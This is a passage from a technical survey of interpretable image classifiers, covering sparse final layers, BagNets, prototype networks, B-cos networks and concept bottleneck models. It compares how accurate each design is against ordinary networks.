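Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the final layer linear but remove most of its weights. In a ResNet-50, each ImageNet class draws on 2,048 features, far more than anyone can take in. Wong and colleagues freeze the backbone and refit the layer with the elastic net, a standard statistical method for finding linear models with few terms. In the simplest case, predicting a number $y$ from features $x$, it chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

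$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^T\beta + \beta_0 - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

The sum measures the error on $N$ examples, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method penalises weights. The term $\|\beta\|_1$, the total of their absolute values, produces zeros because it falls as much when a weight shrinks from 0.1 to 0 as when one shrinks from 1.1 to 1. The squared penalty $\|\beta\|_2^2$ barely falls when a small weight is removed. As $\lambda$ rises, the layer goes from dense to empty, and the user can stop anywhere in between.

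Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best on validation images. With only 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. On Places-10, a dataset of ten kinds of scene, it fell from 83.30% to 77.40%. These losses partly reflect the chosen threshold, and keeping more features could reduce them.

A short explanation is much more faithful to a sparse layer than to a dense one, because it leaves out less of what the layer uses. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights for each ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 74.03% to 58.46% with the dense layer, but only from 72.24% to 69.78% with the sparse layer.

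The features still come from an opaque backbone, and a person has to guess their meaning from pictures. One way to do this is to generate an image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. For ordinary networks these images are often hard to make out, so Wong and colleagues mainly illustrate their method with a network trained adversarially to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. With a dense layer, that network gets 61.23% on ImageNet, almost 13 points less than the ordinary one. A user who wants features that look like recognisable things may therefore lose much more accuracy than the 1.8 points lost to sparsity.

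For the class "quill", the sparse layer relied on a feather-like texture and on a glass bottle in the background. A person can notice and object to such reliance on the background, but making the layer sparse does not remove it.

### Adding up evidence from patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, restrict how much of the image the network can see at once. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which filters one pixel wide replace many of the usual three-pixel ones. As a result, each list of features depends only on a small square patch, $q$ pixels wide, of an image 224 pixels wide. A linear layer scores every patch for every class, and the model averages the scores:

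$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c^T\,\phi(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of $P$ overlapping patches, $\phi$ is the backbone, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. This structure makes the last stage of the computation readable, but the backbone that turns each patch into features remains opaque. A heat map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the class score, and the effects of altering two patches add up if the patches are far enough apart.

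BagNets are more powerful than a linear model on pixels, even though they average over patches. A BagNet could tell the vertical bars from the horizontal ones because its backbone can first detect whether each patch contains a vertical bar, and the model averages only those detection results.

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. Their model reached 80.5% with patches of 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the rise of deep learning on ImageNet. With patches of 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%. The best older methods, which counted local features without a deep network, had reached 75%.

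VGG-16, an ordinary network, gets 90.1%, so BagNets are 2.5 points less accurate with the larger patches and 9.6 points less accurate with the smaller ones. ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison because BagNets derive from it, and the gap to that newer network is probably larger. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for a ResNet-50.

A BagNet ignores how parts are arranged. Five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the model can't detect whether there is a frame between them. It still does well on ImageNet, which suggests that most of the images can usually be classified without this information. VGG-16 still got 79.4% on images that Brendel and Bethge had scrambled to keep the textures but lose the overall shapes.

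The heat maps make it easy to see that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. They also show why a BagNet labelled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith": the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like an apple.

The maps also apply to other networks. When Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that a BagNet with 17-pixel patches marked as most important, a ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.263. It fell only to 0.379 when they chose the squares with the best of four post-hoc methods that had full access to the ResNet-50. So the BagNet was better at locating the ResNet-50's evidence than methods designed to explain that network directly.

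### Resemblance to stored examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of images, much as birdwatchers often justify an identification by saying that a bird's head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's. Most later prototype networks descend from ProtoPNet.

The backbone turns a bird photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own list of features. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all for CUB-200, and each prototype is a list of features of the same length. The model compares a prototype $p_j$ with every cell $z$ and keeps the best match:

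$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

The similarity is high when the squared distance is small, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps it finite when the distance is zero. A final linear layer then computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of the similarities. The grid of similarities also serves as a heat map of where the match occurred.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 with one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Inverting the similarity formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

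At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. If these two prototypes were the only ones, the scores would be

$$\text{clay-coloured: } 3.954 - 0.5 \times 1.447 = 3.23 \qquad \text{Brewer's: } 1.447 - 0.5 \times 3.954 = -0.53$$

and the softmax would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98%. The real network does the same sum with 2,000 similarities, after adjusting the weights.

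For the comparisons to be useful, training has to arrange the features so that birds of one species lie near their own prototypes. Chen and colleagues add two terms to the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\;\|z - p_j\|^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\;\|z - p_j\|^2$$

Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the correct species of image $i$, and $z$ ranges over the cells of that image. The cluster loss is small when at least one cell of every image lies close to a prototype of the correct species. The separation loss has a minus sign, so it falls as the cells move away from the prototypes of other species.

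A learned prototype is a list of numbers that people can't view as an image. After this stage, the method therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that part of a real photograph can represent it. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement has a limited effect on the scores if the prototypes do not move far. The last step refits the final layer.

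A person can see which stored parts an image resembled, where, and how much each resemblance contributed to the prediction. But the backbone, which determines what counts as a resemblance, remains opaque.

### The accuracy of prototype networks

Chen and colleagues described ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to that of an ordinary network, but later comparisons are less favorable. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a ResNet-50 on three datasets with many similar classes. On CUB-200, ProtoPNet gets 79.2% and the ordinary network 83.2%. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, ProtoPNet gets 86.1% and the ordinary network 93.1%. On Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, ProtoPNet gets 76.4%, 11 points lower than the ordinary network's 87.4%.

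Several successors to ProtoPNet tried to use fewer prototypes by sharing them between classes or arranging them in a tree. ProtoTree, for example, uses 202 prototypes on CUB-200 and reaches 82.2% accuracy. A prototype network can appear to beat a baseline on this dataset because its backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs that usually raises accuracy substantially, while the baseline's was not. Dubovik and colleagues note that they pretrained their own CUB-200 backbone on ImageNet instead.

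SIDE freezes a trained backbone and adds a layer that widens the backbone's output into many channels, each of which serves as a prototype. A prototype can only raise a class's score. Training then removes most of the links between prototypes and classes and adjusts the rest to recover the lost accuracy.

With a ResNet-50, SIDE gets 82.7% on CUB-200, 92.8% on the cars dataset and 86.8% on the dogs dataset, which is 0.3 to 0.6 points below the ordinary network. It explains a bird image with about 6 prototypes, while its predecessor InfoDisent needed all 2,048 for similar accuracy. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer backbone, the ordinary network gets 83.4%, InfoDisent 81.4%, and SIDE 82.6% with about 9 prototypes per image. These are some of the best paired results for any design on ImageNet, although much of the computation happens in a frozen backbone that nobody can interpret.

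*OPAL* reports that a prototype network can beat its ordinary counterpart. Its network assigns each class five output channels in advance instead of learning prototypes. The channels compete at every location in the image, and the network keeps each channel's strongest response. These responses form a vector, and the network predicts the class whose fixed direction is closest to it. Across nine backbones and five datasets, OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons, and the average gain over all 45 was 2.94 points.

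The largest gains come where the baseline is weak. With a ResNet-50, OPAL raises accuracy on Stanford Cars from 71.9% to 84.3%, but the same kind of network gets 93.1% in the experiments of Dubovik and colleagues. They used cropped car pictures, which explains some of the difference. On Stanford Dogs they used full images, so cropping does not explain why their ordinary ResNet-50 got 87.4% and the one in *OPAL* got 81.3%. Adding OPAL lowered the latter to 81.0%.

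The gains are smaller and more believable with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer backbone. The ordinary network averages 88.8% over the five datasets, and OPAL averages 90.3%. In an ablation, which switches off parts of the design one at a time, the model still averages 90.1% with the fixed class directions but without the competition and the strongest-response rule. Those two steps tie each channel to a particular place in the image, which makes OPAL readable, and they add about 0.3 points. A network without this interpretability could get the rest of the gain. As with the neural-backed tree, the readable part came with an improvement in training. Unlike the tree on TinyImageNet, OPAL keeps a small lead even over a network with that improvement.

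### What a prototype explains

Prototypes may also fail to show distinct or relevant parts. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) examined the ten prototypes that ProtoPNet had learned for the American goldfinch. Five showed the background, and several showed nearly identical bits of wing. To fix this, they assign each prototype to a separate attention head, a component that learns its own way of relating the parts of an image, and penalise matches outside the bird's outline.

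With a DenseNet-161 backbone, Lin and Wright's new architecture and penalty raised accuracy on CUB-200 from ProtoPNet's 76.13% to 81.69%. Nearly all of the gain came from the architecture, which reached 81.57% without the penalty. Forbidding almost all background lowered accuracy, perhaps because it also removed useful cells at the edge of the bird. Lin and Wright do not report an ordinary network's accuracy, so their result shows that better prototypes can be more accurate, but not how prototype networks compare with ordinary ones.

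A deeper objection, noted by Brendel and Bethge, is that two images can have similar features in a network without sharing anything a person would recognise as similar. When ProtoPNet matches a wing to a stored wing, the viewer may assume that the colour matters, while the network matched the texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation of each learned prototype. This helps, but it brings a post-hoc method back into a design meant to make such methods unnecessary.

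Baniecki and Biecek (2025) strengthened the objection in *Birds Look Like Cars*, published in *Machine Learning*. They found that someone can manipulate a prototype network to give misleading explanations, and they warn that such models create a false sense of security because people tend to see the visual match they expect. A convincing match between an image and a prototype is therefore weak evidence that the viewer has understood the network.

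Dubovik and colleagues tested explanations without relying on viewers' impressions. They used FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds whose parts an experimenter can remove one at a time to see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. ProtoPNet scored particularly low, and SIDE did better. This is progress on whether explanations match the model's behaviour, but it does not show whether a person would interpret a prototype correctly.

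### Networks that reduce to one linear map

The designs described so far leave the backbone almost or entirely unchanged. *B-cos Networks* (2022) proposed changing the basic operation inside it, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to most common architectures.

An ordinary artificial neuron computes the inner product of its weights $w$ and its input $x$, which depends both on the size of the two and on the angle between them. A B-cos neuron scales its weights to length one, written $\hat{w}$, and gives the angle more influence:

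$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^T x \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary inner product. With $B = 2$, a poor match between input and weights produces a much smaller output. For two inputs of length one whose cosines with the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, the ordinary neuron outputs 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3 to 1, while the B-cos neuron outputs 0.81 and 0.09, a ratio of 9 to 1.

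The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to line up with patterns typical of that class. When displayed as an image, the weights tend to look like the object.

For any given image, the cosine factor is just a number that rescales the weights. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix, although the matrix depends on the input. If the first layer multiplies a particular image by a matrix $A$ and the second multiplies the result by $C$, the two together multiply the image by $CA$. The same holds for any number of layers:

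$$f(x) = \widetilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\widetilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\widetilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

Here $a_j$ is the input to layer $j$. The matrix $W(x)$ summarises the whole computation for that image. Multiplying each pixel by its entry in the row for "gull" gives that pixel's contribution to the "gull" score, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

For a given image, many ordinary networks also reduce to a matrix that multiplies the image, plus a remainder. The remainder comes from biases, which are constants that the layers add and that can't be attributed to any pixel. B-cos convolutional networks have no biases, and their matrices are much easier to interpret because their weights align with the image.

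This shows where the score for a single image comes from. It does not provide a rule for other images, because $W(x)$ changes with $x$. Even for the same image, a pixel's contribution is not the amount by which the score would fall if that pixel were blacked out, since the altered image would have a different matrix. Nobody can follow how the network computes the matrix, either.

A complete explanation of a network's output can also be hard to read. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks took large positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image and used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly, but they mostly highlighted edges.

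### What alignment costs

Raising $B$ increases alignment and changes little besides how readable the network is, so it helps isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 93.5% at $B = 1$ to a peak of 93.8% at $B = 1.25$, then fell to 93.2% at $B = 2$ and 92.4% at $B = 2.5$, about one point below its value at $B = 1$. The explanations located objects increasingly well as $B$ rose.

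On ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues compared B-cos versions of 11 convolutional networks with the published accuracy of the originals. With a standard training schedule, the B-cos versions were 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points less accurate. The gap was smallest for ResNet-50, where the B-cos version reached 75.9% and the original 76.1%. B-cos networks compare better with ordinary networks trained without biases, but those are weaker baselines than the networks people would normally choose, which keep their biases.

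Better training widened the accuracy gap between the B-cos and ordinary ResNet-50 from 0.2 to 1.4 points. A longer schedule with more varied images lifted the B-cos version to 79.5%, but the ordinary version gets 80.9% with such a schedule. The gap for ConvNeXt-Tiny was 5.0 points. Böhle and colleagues note that others had carefully tuned this schedule for the ordinary ConvNeXt, and they expect a similar effort to help B-cos networks. That may be right, but the ConvNeXt results show how much a "matched" baseline depends on which model the training was tuned for.

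Vision transformers relate all patches of an image to each other, and how much accuracy their B-cos versions lost depended strongly on size. The smallest was 10.3 points less accurate than an ordinary transformer trained in the same way, and the largest was 0.7 points less accurate. With a few convolutional layers in front, the second-largest was 0.3 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Small networks may lose more because they have little capacity to spare, but Böhle and colleagues did not test this.

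Training such networks from scratch takes a lot of computation. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed in *B-cosification* how to convert an existing network instead. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and biases, if the weights need not have unit length. They remove the biases, raise $B$ to 2 and continue training so that the network can adapt.

B-cos networks also take six colour channels (red, green, blue and their opposites), so that people can view the explanations in colour. Arya and colleagues halve each first-layer weight, then use it for the original channel and use its negative for the opposite channel. Once the inputs are centred around their averages, this gives exactly the same result as before.

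Converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached it 4.7 times faster for a DenseNet-121 and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. They were often more accurate than the original networks. A converted ResNet-18 got 71.1% on ImageNet, compared with 69.8% for the original and 68.7% for a B-cos version trained from scratch. However, the converted network had up to 90 more passes through the data than the original, which might also have improved with them.

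### Whether people can read the readable part

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that researchers have spent more than a decade building and comparing explanation methods but have rarely asked how interpretable the models are, or whether newer models are any better. They add that one must measure, rather than infer, whether the people who rely on a model understand it. They prefer independent evaluators for this because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

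Chen and colleagues chose not to quantify how interpretable ProtoPNet's components are, and relied on the similarity between its reasoning and that of people. Böhle and colleagues placed nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. A B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, while a standard post-hoc method applied to the ordinary network scored about 27%. The difference in locating evidence is large, but the test involved no human participants.

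Wong and colleagues showed annotators pictures of five features that the model uses for a class, without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest. The annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, barely more than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The sparse layer therefore improved people's understanding of the model substantially, while lowering ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points.

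The evidence for neural-backed trees is weaker. Wan and colleagues showed people three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and asked them to find the mistake. People who saw the tree's decisions were right in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 of 600 for those who saw saliency maps. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped a little, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. The test was harder for people using the tree because it hid the tree's last decision, where about 37% of its errors occur.

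In another survey, people classified badly blurred images with the help of two models that disagreed. They sided with the tree in 52% of responses and with the ordinary network in 28%, although each model was right on 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues interpret this as improved trust. It could also mean that a plausible series of decisions persuades people whether or not it is correct.

The table compares each design with the closest ordinary network. Except for BagNets, accuracy is top-1, the share of images for which the network's top guess is correct. Results from before 2025 are historical.

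| Model and backbone | Readable part | Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-backed tree, ResNet18 (2020) | Order of decisions between groups of classes | TinyImageNet | 64.23% | 64.13%; 66.55% with the tree's extra loss | Wan and colleagues |
| Neural-backed tree, EfficientNet (2020) | Same | ImageNet | 76.60% | 77.23% | Wan and colleagues |
| Sparse final layer, ResNet-50 (2021) | Short list of weighted features | ImageNet | 72.24% | 74.03% | Wong and colleagues |
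| Sparse final layer, ResNet-50 (2021) | Same | Places-10 | 77.40% | 83.30% | Wong and colleagues |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches (2019) | Sum of evidence over patches | ImageNet, top-5 | 80.5% | 90.1% (VGG-16, not a close match) | Brendel and Bethge |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches (2019) | Same | ImageNet, top-5 | 87.6% | 90.1% (VGG-16, not a close match) | Brendel and Bethge |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 (2018 design) | Resemblance to stored parts | CUB-200, cropped | 79.2% | 83.2% | Dubovik and colleagues |
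| SIDE, ResNet-50 (2025) | Resemblance to about 6 prototypes | CUB-200, cropped | 82.7% | 83.2% | Dubovik and colleagues |
| SIDE, SwinV2-S transformer (2025) | Resemblance to about 9 prototypes | ImageNet | 82.6% | 83.4% | Dubovik and colleagues |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny (2026) | Five located parts per class | CUB-200 | 85.6% | 84.2%; 85.0% with fixed class directions | *OPAL* |
| B-cos ResNet-50, standard training (2023) | Contribution of every pixel | ImageNet | 75.9% | 76.1% | Böhle and colleagues |
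| B-cos ResNet-50, long training (2023) | Same | ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.9% | Böhle and colleagues |
| Converted B-cos ResNet-18 (2024) | Same | ImageNet | 71.1% | 69.8%, without the further training | Arya and colleagues |

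## Concept bottlenecks on ordinary test images

With prototypes and sparse layers, people have to work out after training what each feature means. A concept bottleneck model predicts the label only from scores for named concepts, so people choose the meanings in advance. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much the concepts reveal about the label and on whether the scores contain only the information their names describe, which is harder to check.

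### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model $f(g(x))$ by resizing one layer to $k$ units, one for each concept. The part up to that layer is $g$, and the rest is $f$. Each training image $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ and a list of concept values $c_i$. The concept loss $L_C$ sums the errors on all $k$ concepts, and the label loss $L_Y$ measures the error on the label.

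Independent training fits each part separately to the true annotations:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

Sequential training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way, but then trains $f$ on the predicted concepts instead of the true ones:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

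$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \Big]$$

Suppose $g$ often misses hooked beaks. After independent training, $f$ weights the beak score as if it were always right. Sequential training can reduce that weight. Joint training can also change the scores themselves to better predict the label, and $\lambda$ controls how closely they must follow the annotations. The result is practically an ordinary network when $\lambda$ is near zero, and it approaches sequential training when $\lambda$ is very large.

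### Results on birds and knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues compared these methods on the 200 bird species of CUB-200 and on 36,369 knee x-rays. For the x-rays, the model uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict a grade of arthritis severity from 0 to 3. They measured the error in these grades as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades.

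| Model | Error on CUB-200 | RMSE on knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.441 |
| Standard network without the narrow layer | 0.173 | 0.443 |
| Network that predicts concepts as a side task | 0.162 | 0.425 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.435 |

On the birds, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the sequential bottleneck's was 6.8 points higher. The standard network has the same narrow layer of 112 units but no concept labels, and removing that layer changed its error by only 0.2 points. The narrow layer itself therefore has almost no effect on accuracy, and the bottleneck models lose accuracy because their 112 units have to match the annotated bird attributes.

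The network with the side task had the lowest error on the bird images, which suggests that concept labels help even without a bottleneck. Error was 3.7 points higher with the joint bottleneck and 8.1 points higher with the sequential one than with that network.

On the x-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks beat the standard network. Most of this gain also seems to come from the labels, since the side task alone lowered the RMSE from 0.441 to 0.425, and the remaining difference of 0.007 is within the variation between training runs. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. Radiologists use these ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts leave out little that matters, whereas the bird attributes have no such role in defining a species.

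### When a bottleneck should help

To understand the x-ray result, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case. The input is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance. Each of $k$ concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. For convenience, the concepts' weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one, as does the target's weight vector. Both models fit their weights by least squares. The standard model learns to predict the target directly from the inputs, using $n$ examples. The independent bottleneck learns the concepts from one set of $n$ examples and the target from another, so it uses twice as many examples in total.

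The excess error is a model's mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. When $n$ is large, it is approximately

$$\text{standard: } \frac{d\,(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)}{n} \qquad \text{bottleneck: at most } \frac{d\,\sigma_C^2 + k\,\sigma_Y^2}{n}$$

The standard model has to estimate $d$ weights from targets that contain both kinds of noise. In the bottleneck, the target's own noise affects only the second step, which has just $k$ weights. Dividing one expression by the other gives the bound:

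$$\frac{\text{excess error of bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is at most $(0.1 + 0.01)/1.1 = 0.1$. If the two noise levels are swapped, the bound rises to $(1 + 0.001)/1.1 \approx 0.91$, and the advantage nearly disappears. The bottleneck therefore helps most when the concepts are few and much less noisy than the target.

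A tenfold advantage can be small in absolute terms. In the favourable case with 10,000 examples, the excess error is about 0.12 for the standard model and 0.012 for the bottleneck, but noise adds an unavoidable 1.1 to the total error of both. With 100,000 examples, the standard model's excess error is about 0.011.

The bound never exceeds 1 if there are fewer concepts than inputs, so in this setting the bottleneck cannot do worse than a model without one. This assumes that the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the target. If a relevant concept is missing, the bottleneck has an approximation error that more data cannot remove.

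### Concepts without hand labelling

Few image collections come with 112 annotations per picture, so most newer bottlenecks rely on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase each into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists measures how well the phrase fits the picture.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods developed, including four from 2023. Post-hoc bottlenecks add a concept layer to a trained network and need only example images of each concept, or just its name if the network is CLIP. Label-free bottlenecks get useful concepts from a language model and use CLIP to train any backbone to score them. LaBo uses a language model to write a fixed number of concepts per class, for a total of 10,000 across the 200 bird species. LM4CV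 gets competitive accuracy on the same birds with 32 concepts.

The right number of concepts is thus unclear, and *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a language-model agent to choose it. The agent proposes concepts, tests them on a small sample of images, and deletes any that support no class or duplicate another concept. If two classes have the same concepts, the agent writes new ones to separate them. On CIFAR-10, this process stopped after four rounds with nine concepts.

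Language models can suggest concepts that are not visible, such as "loud", or that the available images cannot teach. De Santis and colleagues therefore start from what a trained network already detects. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the backbone's features $a$ as a longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the features from that list:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^T(a - b_D) + b_E\big) \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^T h + b_D$$

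ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$, which favours accurate reconstruction from few active entries. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognisable thing. The language model GPT-4.1 names each entry from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. Such a name is only a guess, so De Santis and colleagues have the language model mark which of up to 1,000 images show the named concept, then train an ordinary sequential bottleneck on those marks instead of using the entries directly.

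In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a concept bottleneck by adding entries from a sparse autoencoder one at a time. In each round, they find the images on which the bottleneck and a black-box classifier on the same backbone disagree most, then add the entry that best explains the difference. They report that the bottleneck stays close to the black box's accuracy, and sometimes matches or exceeds it, with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier annotation-free methods. With only a few dozen concepts, a person can also check each name.

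### Accuracy beside linear probes

The natural baseline for these models is a linear probe on the same backbone. With about as many concepts as classes, the language-model agent's bottleneck was on average 3.45 points less accurate than a linear probe across six datasets.

The accuracy gap is usually smaller with stronger backbones. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested four backbones on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and paired each with several vision-language models that supply the concept scores used in training. *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of predictions from sparse concept scores with that of the original networks on the full ImageNet.

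| Backbone | Dataset | Through concepts | Without concepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SigLIP scores | ImageNet100 | 90.12% | 91.30% | Tapli and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, SAIL scores | ImageNet100 | 85.56% | 91.30% | Tapli and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder, SigLIP scores | ImageNet100 | 96.14% | 96.56% | Tapli and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, SAIL scores | Places365 | 35.44% | 47.33% | Tapli and colleagues |
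| Swin-T transformer | ImageNet | 78.72% | 81.46% | Shen and colleagues |
| ViT-L transformer | ImageNet | 86.85% | 87.99% | Shen and colleagues |

Concept bottlenecks lower accuracy on ordinary test images by between 0.4 and nearly 12 percentage points. The largest drop is on Places365, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene, perhaps because short phrases describe scenes less completely than objects. The drop also depends on where the concept scores come from. With the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, it is 1.2 points with one source and 5.7 with another.

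Comparisons between concept bottlenecks often don't account for differences in backbone. On ImageNet, the reported accuracy was 83.97% for LaBo and 71.95% for the label-free bottleneck, but they used different backbones, so little can be inferred about their concepts from the 12-point difference.

### Why random words work

Simple algebra explains how the bottleneck with 512 random words, from the language-model agent study, could be highly accurate.

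In a CLIP bottleneck, each concept score is a weighted sum of the image's features, with weights that come from the concept's text. The final layer then takes a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose an image has only two features, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and that a linear probe computes the "gull" score as $3\phi_1 - \phi_2$. Take two irrelevant words, "handle" and "fifth", whose scores happen to be

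$$s_{\text{handle}} = \phi_1 + \phi_2 \qquad s_{\text{fifth}} = \phi_1 - \phi_2$$

The final layer can give "handle" a weight of 1 and "fifth" a weight of 2:

$$s_{\text{handle}} + 2\,s_{\text{fifth}} = 3\phi_1 - \phi_2$$

This is exactly the probe's score. The bottleneck loses no accuracy, but its explanation for the gull label is that the bird is somewhat "handle" and very "fifth". The same method works with any number of features, if there are at least as many words as features and the words' scores are not redundant. The version of CLIP in the agent study represents an image with 512 numbers, so 512 random words can be enough to reproduce any linear probe.

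This is an extreme case of concept leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names describe. Leakage can also occur with sensible concepts. A score of 0.71 for "grey wing" might indicate one species and 0.74 another, although both mean that the wing is probably grey.

Koh and colleagues saw signs of leakage in their knee x-ray experiments. Normally, correcting two concept values lowered the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with a very small $\lambda$, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The final layer had apparently learned to use the scores as something other than measures of bone spurs and joint space.

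Tapli and colleagues tested a label-free design with meaningless concepts, either random letter strings or terms from a text on Roman law. Both kinds gave over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. In this design, one linear layer predicts the concept scores from the backbone's features and another predicts the label from those scores, so together they amount to a single linear layer.

A bottleneck may therefore match its linear probe's accuracy because it is effectively the same model. When a bottleneck loses no accuracy, its concepts may capture everything relevant, or they may no longer constrain the model. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which is true, but comparing the bottleneck with a control that uses meaningless concepts can help.

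### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

The problem persists even when concepts are labelled by hand. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each photograph's original concept annotations, without the photograph itself. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models reach more than 70%.

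The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because each photograph's annotations came from a single crowdworker and contain mistakes, and a network can detect finer differences than a yes-or-no annotation records. But the gap is large enough that the models may also be using other information.

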